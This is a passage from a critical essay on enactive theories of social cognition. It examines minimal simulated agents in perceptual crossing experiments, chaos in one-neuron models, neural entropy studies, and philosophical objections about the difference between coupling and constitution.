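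Froese and Di Paolo suggested that a self-sustaining interaction might also explain why male fiddler crabs wave their claws in synchrony, although synchrony seems to bring them no selective advantage. The model gives that idea little support.

### Part of a mind, or input to one?

Two criticisms published in 2012 accepted that interaction matters but denied that it is part of cognition. The philosopher Mitchell Herschbach pointed out that enactivists distinguish between interaction as the context of social cognition, as a condition that enables it, and as a constituent of it. Oxygen, for example, enables thinking, but nobody counts it as part of a mind. Herschbach argued that enactivists have no clear way of separating enabling conditions from constituents. They therefore risk the coupling-constitution fallacy, the alleged error of inferring that something is part of a mind from the fact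 that it interacts with that mind. He preferred to explain social cognition through mechanisms inside individuals who are embedded in social surroundings. He thought this kept much of what enactivists want to say about how the social and individual levels are related.

Michael and Overgaard (2012) argue in *Interaction and social cognition* that the interaction in the perceptual crossing experiment provides "scaffolding" for social judgments. On their view, it makes each participant's task easier by bringing the right object in front of them more often, but the individual still makes the judgment.

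Froese, Lenay and Ikegami (2012) answered both criticisms in *Imitation by social interaction?* with a model of imitation that copies a human experiment by Charles Lenay and John Stewart. In the experiment, each participant has a sensor and a separate "body" joined by a rigid link. Each sensor detects only the other person's body, and if the links differ in length, the two participants drift sideways together while they stay in contact. Neither participant knows the length of either link, but each can adjust their own with buttons, and they manage to match the lengths by responding to the drift.

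In the model, a network of eight neurons replaces each person. The links began with a mismatch of up to 1.5 units, which the agents typically reduced to near zero within about 1,000 time steps. Often one agent did most of the adjusting at first. After seeing this, Lenay and Stewart checked their human data and found a similar division of roles in a third of the trials. The model's more detailed predictions about roles were only partly successful.

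Froese and colleagues then found that, as in the 2008 pair, touches keep shifting the network's resting point, so the network settles only when the touches stop. The timing of the touches depends on how both agents move, and their movements depend on the touches. Froese and colleagues concluded that the strategy is spread across the whole two-agent system, so nobody can cleanly separate an individual mechanism from its input.

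This doesn't answer Herschbach's objection. One would expect a device for processing input to go idle without it. The agents are tightly coupled, but his complaint was that enactivists treat coupling as if it were constitution, and even tight coupling does not amount to constitution. The model's main purpose was to show that neither agent needs a mechanism for comparing its own body with the other's, and it does show this. But evolution had already fixed which button corrects which drift, just as Lenay and Stewart had told their participants which button to press. Froese and colleagues accept this limitation, and mention a pilot study in which people succeeded without knowing what the buttons did. They also accept that a distributed explanation of the human behaviour would depend largely on evidence about what happens inside the participants.

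### Asking people to cooperate

Michael and Overgaard's criticism had a practical side, since someone who clicked at random moments in the original experiment would still have hit the partner most of the time. To show that interaction contributes to people's judgments, an experimenter first needs participants whose judgments pick out the partner.

Froese and Di Paolo (2011), in *Toward Minimally Social Behavior*, used further simulations to predict that people would distinguish the partner better if the task required coordination, and not just detection. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, tested this on 17 pairs of volunteers in Tokyo. They told each pair that they were a team in a tournament and should help each other. Each pair played 15 one-minute trials, with one click per person per trial. A correct click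 earned the team a point and a wrong one lost it a point, but nobody learned the results until the experiment ended. The shadow was now 150 units from the partner.

The median player was right in 92 per cent of clicks. More to the point, a touch from the partner was now more likely to prompt a click than a touch from anything else:

| Object touched | Contacts | Clicks | Clicks per 100 contacts |
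|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17 |
| Shadow | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65 |
| Static object | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20 |

These counts give a rough estimate of how much the players' judgment added. If every contact had been equally likely to prompt a click, about 73 per cent of clicks would have landed on the partner, because most contacts were with the partner. The actual figure was 88 per cent. Counting only the partner and the shadow, the expected figure is 85 per cent and the actual figure 91. The players had learned to tell the two apart, but the stability of mutual contact still accounted for most of their success.

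Success also tended to be shared. Both players clicked correctly in 131 trials and only one did in 76. If each player had succeeded independently at the overall rate, the expected numbers would have been about 112 and 114. Part of the difference may be because some pairs were better than others. When both players were right, the most common gap between their clicks was less than two seconds, although neither could sense the other clicking.

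After each click, players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (clear experience). Ratings averaged 3.11 when both players were right and 2.75 when only one was. Wrong clicks averaged 2.89, so being right did not by itself make the partner's presence feel clearer. Froese and colleagues also measured turn-taking, or how evenly the players alternated between moving and keeping still, in the ten seconds before a click. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.23 when both players were right, 0.14 when only one was, and 0.11 before wrong clicks. It was also higher before the clearest experiences than before middling ones. *The Feeling Is Mutual* (Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) likewise links clarity to mutual recognition rather than to one person's recognition of the other.

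The improvement in clicking fits the 2011 model's prediction. The prediction about experience came from enactive theory rather than the model, because the simulated agents have no experiences to report. The experiment did not test the 2010 model's two main predictions, that people could cope with swapped inputs and that they would struggle to stay with a shadow. It also had no comparison group that was not told to cooperate. The shadow's distance, trial length and click limit differed from the original experiment too, so the instruction may not explain all of the improvement.

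In *The enactive theory of social cognition*, Froese says the models show that an embodiment spanning two agents is possible in principle, and he treats the human results as support for the enactive theory. The results answer the worry about random clicking, but Michael and Overgaard can accept all of them. If I keep still and something touches me, and I then move and find it still there, I have good evidence that it is responding to me. Turn-taking may have given each player better evidence of this kind, which each then judged alone. On that account too, more turn-taking would go with clearer experiences.

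One player in the Tokyo experiment is hard to reconcile with a simple version of either view. The player clicked 11 times and was right every time, but each time reported no experience of the partner. Nine of the clicks came in trials where the partner also succeeded, with more turn-taking than average. Froese and colleagues suggest that awareness of another person may also require emotional engagement, which they had not measured.

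## How far do results from very small models generalize?

The coupling-constitution fallacy, which Herschbach accused enactivists of committing, comes from an older dispute about where the mind ends. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a mind can extend beyond the brain. If a man with a failing memory keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories, then on their view the notebook is part of his mind. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that the man's interaction with his notebook doesn't make it part of what does the thinking.

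In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) try to answer the charge with agents that have one neuron each. They accept, for the sake of argument, that cognition happens in the nervous system, then try to prove that the nervous system's activity is partly made up of things outside it.

### One neuron and a bump

The agents are discs on an endless plane. Each has two motors and two sound sensors, and gives off a constant tone that gets fainter with distance. Froese and colleagues first evolved three-neuron agents to approach each other and stay close. They then disconnected one neuron, evolved the agents for a few dozen more generations to restore their performance, and did the same with a second neuron. To their surprise, agents with a single neuron could still do the task, by spiralling towards each other and colliding.

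With a steady input, a single neuron always settles at a resting value. Its activation is one number, and the equation gives each value of that number one rate of change. The activation therefore cannot oscillate, because it would have to pass through the same value once while rising and once while falling. Chaos is irregular activity that never repeats although nothing random drives it. According to the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a smooth system needs at least three changing quantities to be chaotic. With only two, its path lies in a plane and cannot cross itself, so it ends up approaching a point or a loop.

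The usual test for chaos is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Imagine starting two copies of a system in almost the same state. The gap $d$ between them changes over time roughly as

$$d(t) \approx d(0)\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the exponent. If it is negative, the copies converge. If it is positive, a tiny difference grows until the copies are doing quite different things. For the isolated neuron Froese and colleagues found an exponent of −0.414, and for the same neuron during interaction 0.091. Read as rates per unit of simulated time, these mean that the gap halves every 1.7 units in the first case and doubles every 7.6 units in the second. A separate analysis of the neuron's activity suggested that it takes three dimensions to describe.

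Froese and colleagues concluded that the extra dimensions must come from the whole system of two networks, two bodies and their surroundings. Beer had already made a two-neuron network chaotic by giving it a regular wave as input, but nobody would call the source of the wave part of the network. Froese's group therefore adopted a rule from enactivism that a process belongs to a system only if it both supports and depends on some other process in that system. The rule excludes Beer's wave, which would continue regardless of the network, but includes the sound that reaches an agent, which depends on where the agent has just moved.

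### What the chaos proves

When Froese and colleagues let the agents pass through each other, the chaos disappeared. The simulation ran as before until about 175 time units in, when the agents had previously first collided. After that, the agents came to rest exactly on top of each other, and both neurons settled.

Froese and colleagues count this as further support, since it shows that bodies matter as well as networks. But it also exposes a gap in the proof. When the two agents collide in this model, they instantly swap velocities. The theorem concerns smooth systems, and it works because paths in a plane can't cross. A path with jumps can skip over another, so a system with jumps can be chaotic in fewer than three dimensions. The theorem therefore can't be used to infer that this system has at least three dimensions because it is chaotic.

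That gap matters less than it might seem, because the whole system has enough variables for chaos. Two activations, two headings and four position coordinates make eight, or five if we ignore the pair's overall position and orientation. A more practical worry is that the agents have no inertia and regain control immediately after a collision. The swap presumably lasts one simulation step, 0.1 time units, so halving the step would halve the push. Rerunning the model with smaller steps would test whether the chaos persists.

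The philosophical difficulty is harder to fix, because things can form one system without all of them being part of a mind. A thermometer settles on one reading in still air but never settles in turbulent air. Its readings then have more dimensions than the thermometer has, but only because the air does. Froese and colleagues would point out that the thermometer doesn't affect the air. But if we replace it with a thermostat that controls a heater, the readings change the air and the air changes the readings. By the enactivist rule, the thermostat, heater and air then make up one system. That seems right, but nobody would say that the air is part of a mind.

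Adams and Aizawa could therefore accept every measurement in the paper. They asked what makes something part of a *cognitive* system, but the model shows only what makes something part of a system of any kind. Froese and colleagues quote the philosopher Anthony Chemero, who holds that inferring constitution from coupling is a fallacy only when the coupling is linear, roughly when the effects of the parts add up. But the thermostat's coupling with turbulent air is nonlinear too. Froese's criterion for where minds begin is constitutive autonomy, and he says agents like these don't meet it.

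One pair of simulated agents is enough to refute the claim that a network's behaviour in isolation sets the limits on its behaviour when it interacts with another agent. The model doesn't establish how often such pairs occur. Froese and colleagues say that they did not search systematically for other solutions and can't tell how representative this one is.

### Does company make a network more complex?

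Candadai, Setzler, Froese and colleagues (2019) took up that question in *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, using 100 evolutionary runs. Their agents had two neurons and no task. The program selected them only for high neural entropy, a measure of how evenly a network's activity spreads over its possible states. The score ranges from 0, for a network that stays in one state, to 1, for a network that visits every state equally often.

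Pairs that evolved together reached higher entropy than agents that evolved alone. In one of the best pairs, the two agents had entropies of 0.76 and 0.88. When the researchers replaced one of them with a recording of its earlier movements, the other's entropy dropped to 0.47. Most of the agents they tested this way also lost entropy.

Some of this was inevitable, because the solitary agents received no input and two neurons without a changing input can only settle or cycle. Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese (2020) wrote in *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction* that if the effect depends on a limit that disappears with a third neuron, it may "tell us nothing about cognition in multi-dimensional actual brains".

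So they added the third neuron. Interacting agents still had higher entropy than solitary ones, even though a three-neuron network can in principle be chaotic alone. They also evolved agents with a recording from the start, whereas in 2019 Candadai and colleagues had evolved theirs with live partners and used a recording only in testing. The agents evolved with a recording had higher neural entropy than the interacting pairs, although their movements were less complex. It seems that a network can get its complexity from any sufficiently rich stimulation that it has had the chance to adapt to.

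In 2021 Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues applied the idea to an evolutionary puzzle. Human brains appear to have shrunk in the Neolithic, when people began to live in larger settled groups, and parts of the brain are smaller in social wasps than in solitary ones. Perhaps animals that live in groups can manage with smaller brains. The team compared two-neuron agents that evolved in pairs with three-neuron agents that evolved alone, and found no significant difference in entropy (p = 0.79). With ten runs of each kind, this is weak evidence that the two are equal. A second measure, the number of dimensions needed to describe a neuron's activity, was higher in the smaller, social networks.

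Interacting with another agent and having an extra neuron each raised entropy, and neither changed the effect of the other. That is mildly encouraging for scaling, but the comparison only goes from two neurons to three. The claim also changes with the third neuron. A solitary agent with two neurons cannot be chaotic, but one with three can, so the three-neuron result is only that solitary agents did not become as complex as social ones. The impossibility does not extend to a brain with billions of neurons, and only experiments on brains can show whether social interaction makes their activity more complex.

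It is also unclear how much entropy has to do with thinking. A network that output evenly spread random noise would get a nearly perfect score. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't detect whether the parts of a network work together, and that their agents had no task.

### Other solutions to the same task

The perceptual crossing models have faced a tougher test because other researchers have rebuilt them. Sangati and Fukushima (2023), in *PCE simulation toolkit*, complain that the earlier models are hard to replicate and that nobody had released the code. They published their own code and used it to test how much the results depend on pairing each agent with a copy of itself, as nearly all the modellers had done.

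When partners were copies of each other, agents with one or two neurons produced no reliable solutions. With three neurons, 2 of 40 runs succeeded, and with four, 3 of 40 did. When partners came from two separately evolving populations, all ten runs succeeded at every size, including a single neuron.

The one-neuron solution is very simple, and Sangati and Fukushima themselves speak of its "triviality". Both agents travel clockwise round the ring, one slowly and one fast. When touching anything, the slow agent speeds up and the fast agent slows down, each to about 2.5 units per step. If the fast agent runs into its partner's shadow, it slows to 2.5, but the partner senses no contact and stays slow, so the fast agent soon leaves the shadow behind. Both agents change speed at the same time only when they touch each other, and they then stay together.

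The three neurons and the delay that seemed necessary in Froese and Di Paolo's 2010 work turn out to be unnecessary if the partners differ. This kind of discovery doesn't undermine an existence proof, but claims that a model *requires* some ingredient are much more fragile, because they rest on an evolutionary search having failed to find a solution without it. According to Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, the supposed need for a delay prompted psychological studies of people, who probably don't need one.

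Merritt and colleagues ran the most demanding tests. In earlier work they had noticed that many successful agents were in effect cheating by using the static object or the shadow as a cue that the partner was near. They therefore evolved new agents in three settings, one with everything present, one without static objects and one without shadows, and counted those that scored above 0.99 as successes. They then retested all 300 evolved networks from 36,000 starting positions, in trials twice as long and with a finer time step. Finally, they paired the surviving three- and four-neuron agents with one another instead of with copies of themselves. In those pairings, a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance level.

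| Neurons | Runs | Successful after evolution | Successful in the stricter test | Mean score across pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3 | 3 | not tested |
| 3 | 100 | 12 | 10 | 0.779 |
| 4 | 100 | 19 | 13 | 0.841 |

Most pairs either found each other reliably or failed, with few in between, so the means don't describe a typical pair. Some pairs' performance depended on which agent was on which side of the ring, and one pair's score fell from perfect to 0.673 when the agents swapped places. Merritt and colleagues found no property of the individual agents that clearly predicted which pairs would succeed.

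One of the 26 robust agents also faced a decoy, an object that moved back and forth at a fixed rate whatever the agent did. The agent kept crossing the decoy over a large range of settings, as though it had found a partner. Oddly, that range did not include the agent's own typical rhythm. Although only one agent was tested, the result casts some doubt on the idea that success in this task shows sensitivity to a responsive partner.

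In preliminary work, Merritt and colleagues found that most agents that had evolved with a coarser time step failed with a finer one. Those agents had adapted to the simulation as much as to the task. This matters for the other models too, and is one more reason to rerun the 2013 collisions.

### Animals that don't exist

Barbara Webb builds robots that find singing crickets the way real crickets do. The parts of her models correspond to parts of the insect, so a biologist can check whether she has the cricket right. In 2009 she criticised models of invented animals, with Beer's circle-catching agent as her main example. Barandiaran and Chemero, in *Animats in the Modeling Ecosystem*, quote her as saying that the agent's relevance to biology is "dependent on the existence and extent of the mapping" between it and real cognitive systems. Webb had already argued in a 2001 abstract that modellers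 can't assume generality, though it may emerge from studying particular cases.

One commentary, *Some virtues of modeling with both hands*, supported her by arguing that a modeller who checks only behaviour may have described a different mechanism from the one in real organisms. In the perceptual crossing models, for example, a one-neuron agent that changes speed and a three-neuron agent that scans back and forth both find their partners, so we can't tell from success alone whether people resemble either.

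Her critics answered that generality is the aim. Barandiaran and Chemero distinguish models of particular mechanisms from conceptual models, which are used to explore what a theory implies. Their best example is the Baldwin effect, the idea that what animals learn during their lives can steer the evolution of their species. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in a simulation that represented no actual species, and biologists returned to the subject. Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, add the example of John von Neumann's self-replicating machine from the late 1940s. Von Neumann worked out that such a machine must use its own description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. Several years later Watson and Crick found that DNA works this way.

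These are good examples, but they are all successes. Noble and de Pinedo concede that speculative models have vague criteria for success. They ask how long Beer's project should go on before the evidence counts for or against the dynamical view, and have no answer. They also complain that some researchers in artificial life keep rediscovering the same principles.

Froese's work is stronger than Webb's complaint would suggest, because of the experiment in Tokyo. The simulated agents behind it did not correspond to any real animal, but they produced a prediction about people that could have failed. This suggests that a modeller can meet the demand for contact with real animals after building the model instead of before. However, nobody has named a comparable measurement in people that would count against the 2013 model.

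Even if the agents yield a successful prediction, they may not explain *cognition*. In physics, a model as crude as a grid of points following a few general rules can explain how water flows, because both belong to a universality class, a set of systems that behave alike whatever they are made of. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that cognition has no such class. They discuss oil droplets that follow a chemical gradient much as bacteria do. Bacteria do this because they have to feed, while the droplets gain nothing from it, so the two are alike only in how they move.

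Brancazio and Meyer don't include Froese's agents among their cases, but their argument extends easily to them, since his agents don't need anything either. Brancazio and Meyer still think Beer's agents can serve as existence proofs, and can also explain a behaviour by setting out the possible paths of an agent together with its surroundings. The 2008 analysis of the travelling pair, with its moving resting point, explains in this way how two things keep together, whether or not either of them has a mind.

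### From insects to people

The longest extrapolation is from agents like these, two discs bumping together, to abstract human thought, such as working out a proof with closed eyes. Froese and colleagues set the problem aside in a 2013 footnote, admitting that abstract thought is a challenge for their approach because it does not seem to involve the surroundings in any essential way.

De Jaegher and Froese (2009), in *On the Role of Social Interaction in Individual Agency*, call the distance between insect-level behaviour and human cognition the "cognitive gap". They think it looks uncrossable mainly because people assume that cognition depends on the brain alone, in which case the only way to get from an insect to a human being is to add more machinery to the brain. They propose that social interaction supplies part of what is missing.

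De Jaegher and Froese's simplest case is two people who meet in a narrow corridor, step to the same side, then both step to the other, and end up in an encounter neither wanted. A more important case comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. A baby reaches for a toy and can't get it, so an adult hands it over. After enough repetitions, the failed grasp becomes a way of asking, and eventually pointing, a new ability that neither of them planned. De Jaegher and Froese add that people also use such abilities alone, when they talk to themselves and think in a language they learned from others. They present these ideas as an exploration and grant that no existing robot is an agent in their demanding sense.

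This is a plausible account of how children come to think, and many computationalists would agree with it. But it doesn't follow that other people are part of the thinking once the child has learned to do it alone. Adams and Aizawa could repeat their complaint here, with a teacher in place of the notebook.

The simulations offer the proposal limited support. Interaction can close the gap only if agents keep some of what they gain from it when they are alone, and in the models of neural complexity they do not. Candadai and colleagues found that agents from interacting pairs, once cut off from their partners, had less neural complexity than agents that had evolved alone. They reasonably conclude that an infant may not need a complex brain to take part in complex interactions. But their agents' connections stayed fixed during each trial, so the agents could not learn from their partners. A model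 of Vygotsky's baby would need agents that change through their interactions, and a test of what they can do alone afterwards.
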